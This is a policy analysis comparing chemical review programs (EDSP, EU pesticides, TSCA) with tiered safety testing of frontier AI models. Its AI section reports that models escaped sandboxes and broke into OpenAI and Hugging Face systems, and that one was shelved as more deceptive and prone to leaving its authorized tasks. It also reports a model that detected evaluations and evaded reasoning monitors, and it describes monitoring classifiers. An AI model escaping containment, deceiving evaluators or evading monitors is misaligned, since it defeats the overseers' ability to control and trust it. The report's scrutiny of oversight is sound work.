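Waiting can be reasonable if a much better test is about to arrive, but the two ToxCast models replace only four of the 11 assays. Those four cost $161,700 at EPA's 2026 prices, or 19 percent of the cost of the full battery. Companies would save about $6.6 million across the 41 List 2 pesticides. Meanwhile, EPA went for years without data from the other seven assays on those pesticides.

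Delaying decisions can also use up capacity. Little describes "queue-related overhead", the extra work of keeping track of a long queue, which slows service and makes the queue longer. EPA prepared List 2, let it become outdated, and later sorted pesticides into three new priority groups. Both efforts took staff time that could have gone into ordering or reviewing tests.

Other parts of the program's history don't fit a queue. During the 13 years before the first orders, EPA had no validated battery, so the screening stage did not yet exist. Then 15 chemicals dropped out of List 1, which shortened the queue without producing new Tier 1 data. In the fall of 2024, after more than a decade without Tier 1 orders for a new list, EPA sent 24 data call-ins in two months. There is no sign that capacity suddenly increased at the time, so new leadership, the 2023 plan and the approaching court settlement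 are more likely explanations.

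## Chemical reviews with binding deadlines

Under the EDSP, a pesticide stays on sale while its assessment is unfinished, and the testing has no deadline. Other chemical programs differ on one or both points, so comparing them with the EDSP gives a rough test of how much each point matters. The European Union also assesses pesticides for endocrine disruption, but its approvals expire. EPA reviews new industrial chemicals under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), and a company generally can't make or import one until the agency decides.

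### How the EU assesses pesticides

The EU generally approves the active ingredient of a pesticide for ten years, after which the company can apply for renewal. One or more member countries draft an assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviews it with the other countries. The European Commission and the member countries then decide, as EFSA's *Pesticide active substances* explains.

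The EU's current criteria for endocrine disruptors have applied since late 2018. A chemical meets them if it harms an animal or its offspring, acts through hormones, and plausibly causes the harm through that hormonal action. The EU was also late, as a 2009 law had required the Commission to present draft criteria by December 2013.

The EU's 2018 guidance sets out the assessment in steps:

1. The company gathers its own studies and the published research. It separates signs of hormonal activity from signs of harm.
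2. Reviewers check whether the studies cover harm linked to estrogen, androgen, thyroid hormones and hormone production well enough. If they do and show no such harm, the assessment ends there.
3. If the studies of harm are incomplete, reviewers look at hormonal activity. If good data show none, the assessment also ends. Otherwise the company has to supply more data.
4. If there is evidence of harm, reviewers examine whether hormonal activity explains it.

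This nearly reverses the EDSP's original order, because it starts with the long animal studies that the EDSP left to Tier 2. EPA's rebuilt program now does much the same when it has a modern reproduction study.

The company pays for any missing studies. Under rules the Commission added in 2018, EFSA can pause a renewal review for three to 30 months while the company produces endocrine data. As late as September 2025, EFSA published a statement on one company's proposed testing strategy and timetable for producing such data.

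If reasons outside the company's control delay the review so long that an approval would expire before it ends, the Commission extends the approval. An old pesticide therefore usually stays on sale during the pause, while a new one stays off the market. If the chemical turns out to be an endocrine disruptor, it loses its approval unless exposure is negligible or farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to crops.

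### What the EU has decided

Before 2018 the EU used interim criteria based mainly on whether a chemical already had certain cancer or reproductive hazard classifications. By an early count, EFSA had published 41 conclusions since 2014 that explicitly covered endocrine effects, 15 on new substances and 26 on renewals. It had concerns about 15 substances and no specific concerns about 24, though it wanted more studies on two of those 24.

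The interim criteria matched these concerns poorly. The campaign group PAN Europe said in *EFSA's report on endocrine disrupters challenges DG SANTE's work* that six of the 15 substances did not meet the criteria and that the results for two were inconclusive. It also complained that the Commission was considering longer approvals for ten of the 15.

The 2018 criteria have led to bans. PAN Europe's *Hormone disrupting pesticides (EDCs)* names five substances that EFSA found to be endocrine disruptors: triflusulfuron-methyl, asulam-sodium, benthiavalicarb, metiram and clofentezine. EFSA reached its findings on the last four between 2021 and 2023. Asulam-sodium had never been approved in the EU, and the Commission refused to renew approval of the other four substances in late 2023. These five cases can't be used to calculate how often substances fail, since the list leaves out those that passed.

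The refusals came about five years after the new criteria took effect, and some approvals had run far past their original end dates. The EU had approved metiram for ten years from July 2006, and extensions kept it on the market for seven more. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled, in cases brought by PAN Europe and others, that the Commission may not grant such extensions automatically.

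The EU has nevertheless taken pesticides off the market for endocrine disruption, whereas the EDSP has not even produced the wildlife data its scientists asked for in 2015. When an approval is about to expire, the Commission must act, even if only to extend it, and opponents can challenge each extension.

### The 90-day clock for new industrial chemicals

In June 2016, Congress began requiring EPA to make a determination on every new industrial chemical before production starts. Previously, a company could start production 90 days after notifying EPA unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted. EPA made a formal determination on about 20 percent of new chemicals and "dropped" the other 80 percent from review, which let them go to market, according to its *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*.

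EPA still has 90 days to review a new chemical, starting when it accepts the manufacturer's notice as complete. One manufacturer spent six weeks on errors in EPA's computer system before the 90 days began, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. During the review, EPA staff estimate the chemical's hazards, its releases and people's exposure to it, then decide whether to clear the chemical, restrict it or require tests first.

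EPA can extend the period by up to 90 days for good cause, but it has to publish its reasons, and opponents can challenge them in court. Between 2016 and early 2023, it did this only once, because of a government shutdown. Instead, companies "voluntarily" suspend the review period. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) reports that EPA obtained suspensions in almost all cases that ran past 90 days and therefore doesn't consider those deadlines missed.

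Many companies agree to a suspension even though they can't make the chemical during it, probably because refusing could be worse. If EPA has too little information on day 90, the law requires EPA to issue an order that restricts the chemical or blocks it until the company has done more tests.

GAO counted the actual days from receipt to completion. The table compares ordinary notices with notices for new microorganisms, which have the same 90-day limit.

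| Year EPA finished the review | Ordinary notices done in 90 days | Ordinary notices that took more than 180 days | Microorganism notices done in 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 7% | 53% | 93% |
| 2018 | 3% | 89% | 73% |
| 2019 | 14% | 69% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8% | 70% | 92% |
| 2021 | 6% | 71% | 97% |
| 2022 (to mid-May) | 0% | 90% | 65% |

EPA met the deadline for most microorganisms and almost never met it for ordinary chemicals. The legal deadline and the default were the same for both, so the difference must come from the work involved. EPA receives few microorganism notices, and their review omits some of the usual steps.

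The table covers only finished reviews, so it leaves out the slowest cases. EPA received notice P-17-0288 on April 14, 2017, and its *Premanufacture Notices (PMNs) and Significant New Use Notices (SNUNs) Table* (2025) listed no final decision on it almost eight years later.

### The backlog in 2025 and 2026

On April 1, 2025, EPA had 427 notices under review. It was working on 291 of them. For the other 136, it was waiting for companies to provide information (55) or sign an order (81). EPA also had 137 applications for exemptions, mostly for chemicals made in small quantities, which brought the total to 564.

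Most of the recent growth in the backlog came in fiscal 2021 to 2023, when EPA received 666 valid notices and closed 476. In fiscal 2024 it received 192 and closed 216, so the backlog should have shrunk by about 24. If every review took 90 days, then by Little's law only about 47 notices would be open at any time at the 2024 intake. At the 2024 rates, EPA would need about 16 years to cut the backlog from 427 to 47.

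EPA has not kept up even that progress. *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), by the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade group, reports that 453 new chemicals were under review on May 28, 2026. Of these, 416 had waited more than 90 days and 307 more than a year. *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives a total of 571 on June 1, including exemptions. That was 13 fewer than in January but slightly more than EPA's own total 14 months earlier.

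EPA has created a faster process for low-volume exemptions, which have a 30-day limit, and the trade group agrees that these reviews are now progressing. Beveridge & Diamond still expected EPA to exceed that limit through the rest of 2026.

EPA blames the delays mainly on a lack of staff. The 2016 law required about five times as many determinations, while funding stayed roughly level for six years. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had two human health assessors. Its parent office had 305 staff for all its TSCA work and estimated that it needed 374. Companies add to the delay by sending information late, which forces EPA to redo its assessments.

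### What delay and haste cost

Sixteen of the 19 manufacturers GAO interviewed had experienced delays. Eleven said the review process had hurt relations with customers, and ten said it had cost them money. GAO did not check these claims, and the sample was too small to represent the industry.

Six manufacturers also said the process favored older chemicals. This could harm the public as well as the companies, because some new chemicals replace more dangerous ones. Industry groups told GAO that new chemicals are typically safer than the ones they replace. An environmental group replied that the law exists to ensure a thorough review, so speed is the wrong way to judge EPA's performance.

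The trade group also links the reviews to a fall in submissions after 2016. EPA's figures make that link less clear, because the sharp drop came in fiscal 2019, when notices fell from 413 to 202. The new, higher fees for companies that EPA finalized in October 2018, the first month of that fiscal year, may explain some of the drop.

Pressure to meet a deadline can also weaken a review. EPA's inspector general investigated internal complaints that the agency was putting the 90-day deadline ahead of safety, and found inconsistencies in the process and too few resources, according to Chemical Processing's *Questions Persist on EPA’s New Chemicals Review Process*.

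EPA's records show that changing assumptions can speed up decisions. In May 2017 the agency received six related notices, and that July it provisionally found that the chemicals might present an unreasonable risk to health and the environment. Two years later it cleared all six, after the company supplied new information about the environmental hazard and EPA began to assume that workers would use suitable protective equipment.

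Between fiscal 2018 and 2019, the number of notices EPA cleared without restrictions rose from 42 to 267, while the number cleared with restrictions fell from 151 to 79. The assumption about protective equipment may explain part of this change. EPA later abandoned a similar assumption in its reviews of chemicals already in use, reasoning that some employers break safety rules and that the rules do not cover all workers. A high number of decisions therefore does not by itself show that a review program is working well.

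Few reviews end in an outright block. EPA closed 2,267 notices between June 2016 and April 2025:

| Outcome | Notices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Cleared with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Blocked, at least until the company supplied more data | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

A federal appeals court later threw out nine of the 23 blocking orders. Many more products may have been blocked in effect, since a company that expects a refusal or can't wait for a decision has good reason to withdraw. Opponents can also challenge EPA approvals in court. *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that two nonprofit groups did so in August 2026 over two chemicals for making semiconductors.

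### Separating the deadline from the default

TSCA also covers chemicals already in use. Like the pesticides in the EDSP, these chemicals stay on sale during the review, but unlike the EDSP, the TSCA review has a deadline for each stage. EPA had three years, plus a possible six-month extension, to evaluate the risks of the first ten chemicals. It finished one evaluation essentially on time and the other nine between two and seven months late.

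Each evaluation found an unreasonable risk, so EPA had a year to propose a rule to remove that risk. By February 2023 it had proposed one rule, for asbestos, four months late. The deadlines for the other nine had passed at least a year earlier. Some of the delay came from EPA reopening several evaluations to correct what it saw as legal and scientific weaknesses.

| Program | While the case is open | Deadline | Result |
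| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDSP wildlife tests | Pesticide stays on sale | None for testing | 17 chemicals still without a final decision after almost 11 years |
| EU pesticide renewals | Pesticide usually stays on sale through extensions | Yes, with a pause of up to 30 months | Four endocrine disruptors refused renewal in 2023, after long extensions |
| TSCA, chemicals in use | Chemical stays on sale | Three and a half years to evaluate, one more to propose a rule | Ten evaluations finished; one rule proposed by February 2023 |
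| TSCA, new chemicals | Company can't make the chemical | 90 days, plus up to 90 more | 216 notices closed in fiscal 2024; two-thirds of open cases over a year old in May 2026 |

The first ten TSCA evaluations suggest that a deadline helps even when the product stays on sale. EPA finished them within about four years, less time than it has spent deciding whether to order the EDSP wildlife studies. But the deadline worked much better for the scientific evaluations than for the rules that would restrict sales, and the EDSP stalled at a similar point.

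A manufacturer can't sell a new chemical until EPA reviews it and loses money every month it waits, so its trade group publishes the backlog and lobbies for faster reviews. Industry also pays fees that cover part of EPA's costs. EPA's power to collect them was due to expire in September 2026, and renewing it in some form had broad support (Environmental Law Institute, *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026*, 2026). Congress extended it that month (Bergeson, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, 2026). Pesticide makers have no comparable reason to want a larger EDSP.

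These programs differ in too many ways to measure the effect of either rule precisely. The office that runs TSCA had far more staff than the EDSP. TSCA also doesn't set a minimum list of tests for a new chemical. EPA can often decide on one using models and data on similar substances, whereas a Tier 2 study takes years.

The EU is a closer match because it looks for the same hormonal effects in pesticides. But EU regulators can generally refuse a pesticide once they identify it as an endocrine disruptor, while EPA also has to judge whether people's actual exposure is dangerous. Companies can dispute that additional judgment.

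The 2016 change to TSCA is the best evidence on the default because it involved the same agency and the same kind of chemical. EPA had been making determinations on a fifth of new chemicals, and once the change required one for every new chemical, a long queue formed. Some of the queue came from the extra work and flat funding, so an agency with more staff might have avoided much of it.

Applying the same default to pesticides already in use would mean withdrawing hundreds of products that farmers rely on, most of which might prove harmless. The EU's rule on extensions is a milder option. An approval can continue while regulators are responsible for the delay, but a company that submits its data late risks losing its approval.

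## How AI models are assessed in tiers

Developers of the most capable AI models also start with a quick screen and follow it with slower tests. As with a new industrial chemical, customers can't use an unreleased model until a review ends. But the developer usually reviews its own model, and it also chooses the thresholds and runs most of the tests. Its staff may be using the model long before the public can.

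The initial screen of an AI model is mostly automated and includes question sets on biology, simulated hacking tasks, and coding and research problems. Slower work follows if the model reaches a capability threshold, defined by the harm it could help someone cause, or if the developer can't rule out that it has. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model or to defeat its safeguards. In a human uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts it with ordinary resources such as the internet, and researchers compare the results. Outside organizations may also run their own tests.

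### Anthropic's thresholds and Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- It could stand in for the few world-leading specialists needed to develop new ones.
- It has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results.
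- It could automate or dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields. For now Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

The research threshold is the most precisely defined. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation plausibly explained much of the change. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold gain each year, so doubling the speed would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

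No single test determines whether a model has crossed these lines. Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance in 2024 because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them. Its staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, which can be hard to do. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but Anthropic (2026) added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, which was a sensible way to handle an ambiguous screen because the closer examination did not have to wait for a clear positive.

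Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering its models every three to six months, so most releases do not get their own report. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analyzed. For a model that only its staff use, it gives itself 30 days to publish after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

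Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve if the argument depends heavily on other developers' models posing similar risks. Outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can also request a review. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, but the policy does not yet require them to finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

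### OpenAI's thresholds and stages

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main thresholds, High and Critical, which apply separately to cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. Under the framework, OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who accept or reject its recommendations under the oversight of a board committee. The Decoder describes the testing as automated procedures backed by in-depth reviews.

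In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a second set of gates. A model passes through three stages, with a safety review before each move. The details below come from 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Containment and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended, and whether monitors can detect it if it does not |
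| Internal use | Employees, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | The model's training, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside testing of the most capable models |
| Public release | Individuals and organizations | The model's training, filters and later investigation of misuse | None |

By default, a model stays at its current stage until it passes. That protects the public only if the research stage is safe, and in July 2026 it was not. During an internal hacking evaluation, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

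*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) quotes chief scientist Jakub Pachocki as saying that OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company had in effect screened the model informally and got a false negative. The test itself also caused the harm, so a review before release could not have prevented it.

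OpenAI then extended its monitoring with classifiers that check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and they add roughly 20 percent to the computation. The company now requires them for all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its Sol model.

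The monitors caught a smaller escape on September 20, when an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. They detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI's control system can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Most of the delay in September seems to have come before anyone gave such an order, so a more relevant change is that the system now pauses the work automatically when it detects internet access.

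EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its containment is unbreakable. California has sued the company, alleging that its agents escaped testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

### Google DeepMind and the EU code

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company sets an alert below each level so that it can evaluate a model nearing that level more closely while there is still time to prepare safeguards. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, an internal governance body must approve a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release.

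The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. A company that signs it defines its own risk tiers, tests each model against them, brings in independent evaluators in most cases, and reports to the EU's AI Office. It also agrees to put a model on the market only if it judges the risks acceptable. The AI Office doesn't approve models in advance, though the European Commission can demand changes afterward and impose fines.

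It is less certain how far the code applies to models used only inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its EU and California obligations, applies to models released to outsiders. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The July escape seems to be such a case.

| Framework | Trigger for closer work | Who decides | While the work is unfinished |
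| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | A model reaches a threshold or can't be shown to be below it | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and trust | Managers may delay, but no general rule requires it |
| OpenAI | A High or Critical rating, or a move to a new stage | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The model stays at its current stage |
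| Google DeepMind | An alert threshold or critical capability level | Internal governance bodies | A model at a critical level for misuse awaits approval of its safety case |
| EU code | The company's own risk tiers | The company, with later enforcement by the Commission | The company should not release the model |

### Astra, from first warning to release

OpenAI's Astra models went through most of these steps in the second half of 2026. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced "preliminary evidence" that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) reported that OpenAI had concluded an upcoming model, apparently Astra, needed additional safety measures before launch.

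| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| August 7 | OpenAI begins monitoring all use of Astra with tools |
| August 18 | It announces the possible Critical rating, a pause of about two weeks in some reinforcement learning, and a hold on its largest training run |
| Early September | It concludes that the upcoming model needs stronger safeguards |
| September 20 to October 1 | It pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models after the second escape |
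| September 28 | News organizations report that it has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | It releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is the clearest case of a company's own tests stopping a product. According to Reuters ("OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports", September 2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

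OpenAI probably lost less by this decision than a drug or pesticide maker would by shelving a product. Customers already had an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra arrived within about two months. Still, the company gave up a planned release during intense competition, apparently without any outside authority forcing it to.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical, its most dangerous category, for cybersecurity, and High for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement. Its framework allows the release of a Critical model if safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI released the model about three months after the first public warning, but that interval does not accurately measure testing time because OpenAI was changing the model and the safeguards throughout.

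GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was under evaluation, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. "GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes these findings from the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes its test results. If a model can detect a test, good behavior in that test is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use, and running the same test more often would not fix this.

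### Outside assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors study models during training and internal use, which brings some outside scrutiny to the stages where the escapes occurred.

Apollo's work is close to a true second tier. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI investigating four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out this behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Goodfire will analyze models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's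 researchers.

The terms between OpenAI and Apollo limit what the public will learn. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

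In September, chief executive Sam Altman promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz agreed, though he praised the choice of assessors and the work they planned. The right to disclose a refusal is a real safeguard, because a pattern of refusals would be informative. But four months is a long time in this industry, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on the market before Apollo could have finished.

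### Government testing

Two specialist government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release under agreements with developers. They can bring expertise that companies lack, particularly on national security. Neither can block a release on its own, so a developer can launch a model before they finish testing it.

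The US government moved toward a more formal system on June 2, 2026, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Section 3 tells national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a framework around it, as Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains. The process has these steps:

1. A developer asks whether its unreleased model qualifies as a "covered frontier model".
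2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before release.
3. The government tests the model and may share its findings with the developer.

The order calls the framework voluntary and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Just Security argued that the order could not lawfully require licensing without authority from Congress. The 30 days are therefore for testing, and a developer needs no approval when they end.

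Events made this design outdated within two weeks. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). These were apparently Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

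The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. This dispute made it reasonable to ask, as Lee (2026) did in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, whether officials had singled Anthropic out. OpenAI's experience later that month suggests that the policy was broader. The administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in steps and to let the government approve access customer by customer, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. OpenAI complied but said that government control over access should not become the long-term norm, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

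Critics with different perspectives reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* described the framework as voluntary "in name only". That description fits the Anthropic case best, because the government used a binding legal power. OpenAI complied with a request, although it had just seen what happened to a competitor. Just Security's legal argument does not rule out this kind of pressure, since the Commerce Department relied on existing export controls.

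Developers and the public don't know the rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* described case-by-case interventions without clear standards. The administration reportedly finalized its framework in early August but did not publish it, and it was still refusing to release information in early November, according to "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (The Information, November 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a public hacking benchmark could help attackers or let developers train for the test. It is harder to justify keeping secret who decides, how long a decision can take, and how a company can appeal.

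RANE warned that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Nineteen days is short compared with almost any chemical review, but it can still be expensive for a company whose models may be outdated within months.

### Changes to thresholds and commitments

Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, and often have. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. The most contested change came in February, with version 3.0.

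The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to follow alone.

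Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. If Anthropic paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose influence over safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected some people to be upset, but pointed out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy if competitors did not make similar commitments.

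Not everyone accepted this reasoning. In November 2026, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its organizers cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026). The objection is strong because a promise to pause matters most when pausing is hard. If competition is enough to cancel the promise, the promise offers little protection in a race. The effects may also extend beyond one company since, as GovAI notes, California, New York and the EU have all drawn on such frameworks in their laws.

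Anthropic kept some conditional commitments for models past the research threshold. It will delay if it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such a case and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Neither commitment applies in an ordinary race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive. Anthropic may still pause then, as version 3.1 made explicit in April, but its managers decide whether to do so.

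Anthropic also changed how often it runs comprehensive evaluations. It originally required them every three months, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late. It then began requiring them after six months of improvements made after a model's initial training, or after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. It had found that the shorter schedule led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. This is a good reason for the change, provided that models do not improve too much between evaluations.

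Anthropic also changed its research threshold in July 2026, specifying that a model would not cross it if overall AI progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. This is defensible because the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. But five months earlier, the company had reported that it was hard to rule out that the older threshold had been crossed. A developer that adjusts a threshold as its models approach it invites the same suspicion as EPA did when it re-evaluated its wildlife results.

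OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, which lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, The Decoder reported. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The company's more recent proposals are stricter about training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the rules for putting them into practice.

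## Which bottlenecks carry over to AI assessment

Of the five causes that delayed the EDSP, two also affect AI assessment. These are too little capacity for slow tests and criteria that change after the results come in. Two more apply in part. The fifth, slow validation, mostly does not apply, because AI tests go out of date faster than anyone could validate them by EPA's methods.

| Cause of delay in the EDSP | Closest equivalent for AI models | Does the parallel hold? |
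| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow validation | Developers can use new tests at once, but many soon stop being informative | No |
| Scarce capacity for confirmatory tests | Outside testers get little time, and results of human trials can arrive after the model is outdated | Yes |
| Escalation without an owner or date | Frameworks name an owner, but rarely a date for the slow tests | Partly |
| Criteria changed after results | Developers revise thresholds as their models approach them | Yes, often for a better reason |
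| A default that favors waiting | Waiting costs the developer sales, but its staff can use the model in the meantime | Partly |

### Tests that expire

EPA went 13 years without a test battery it could lawfully use. An AI developer can use a new test as soon as it appears, but it may not stay useful for long. ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a model explores and solves unfamiliar environments. "ARC-AGI-3" (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that people could solve all the environments, while the best models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup, according to results quoted in "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

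FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, became too easy for the best AI models in 14 months. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5 percent, according to "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as the newsletter Latent Space reported. FrontierMath measures general ability, but tests of dangerous abilities are becoming too easy as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and describes this as the most the test can measure.

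Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at 60 benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably tell the top models apart and their scores are near the highest anyone has seen. Their index compares the gap between the best score (*s*₁) and the fifth best (*s*₅) with the standard error of that gap:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*

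*S* = exp(−*R*²)

*S* runs from 0 to 1, and the team counted 0.7 or more as high saturation. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the top five models score between 92 and 95 percent. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results, the method replaces the number of questions with its square root, in this case 20. The standard error is then about 8 points and *S* is 0.86, which is high. With the ordinary standard error for 400 questions, *S* would be 0.05.

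By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated. That count depends heavily on the square root, although the ranking of benchmarks changes little without it. Among benchmarks under two years old, 43 percent were already saturated, compared with 55 percent of those over five years old, but the difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to reduce saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions.

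One response is to make tests much harder. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that benchmarks now last months instead of years, and recommends that the best models initially score 0.1 to 10 percent. ARC-AGI-3 met that standard, but within eight months the top score had still risen most of the way to the maximum. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that easy questions are the first to stop providing information as models improve, so a test loses precision well before any model scores 100 percent.

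In a tiered system, a saturated screen for dangerous abilities flags every model. Every model then goes on to the second tier, so the screen saves no testing and the bottleneck moves there.

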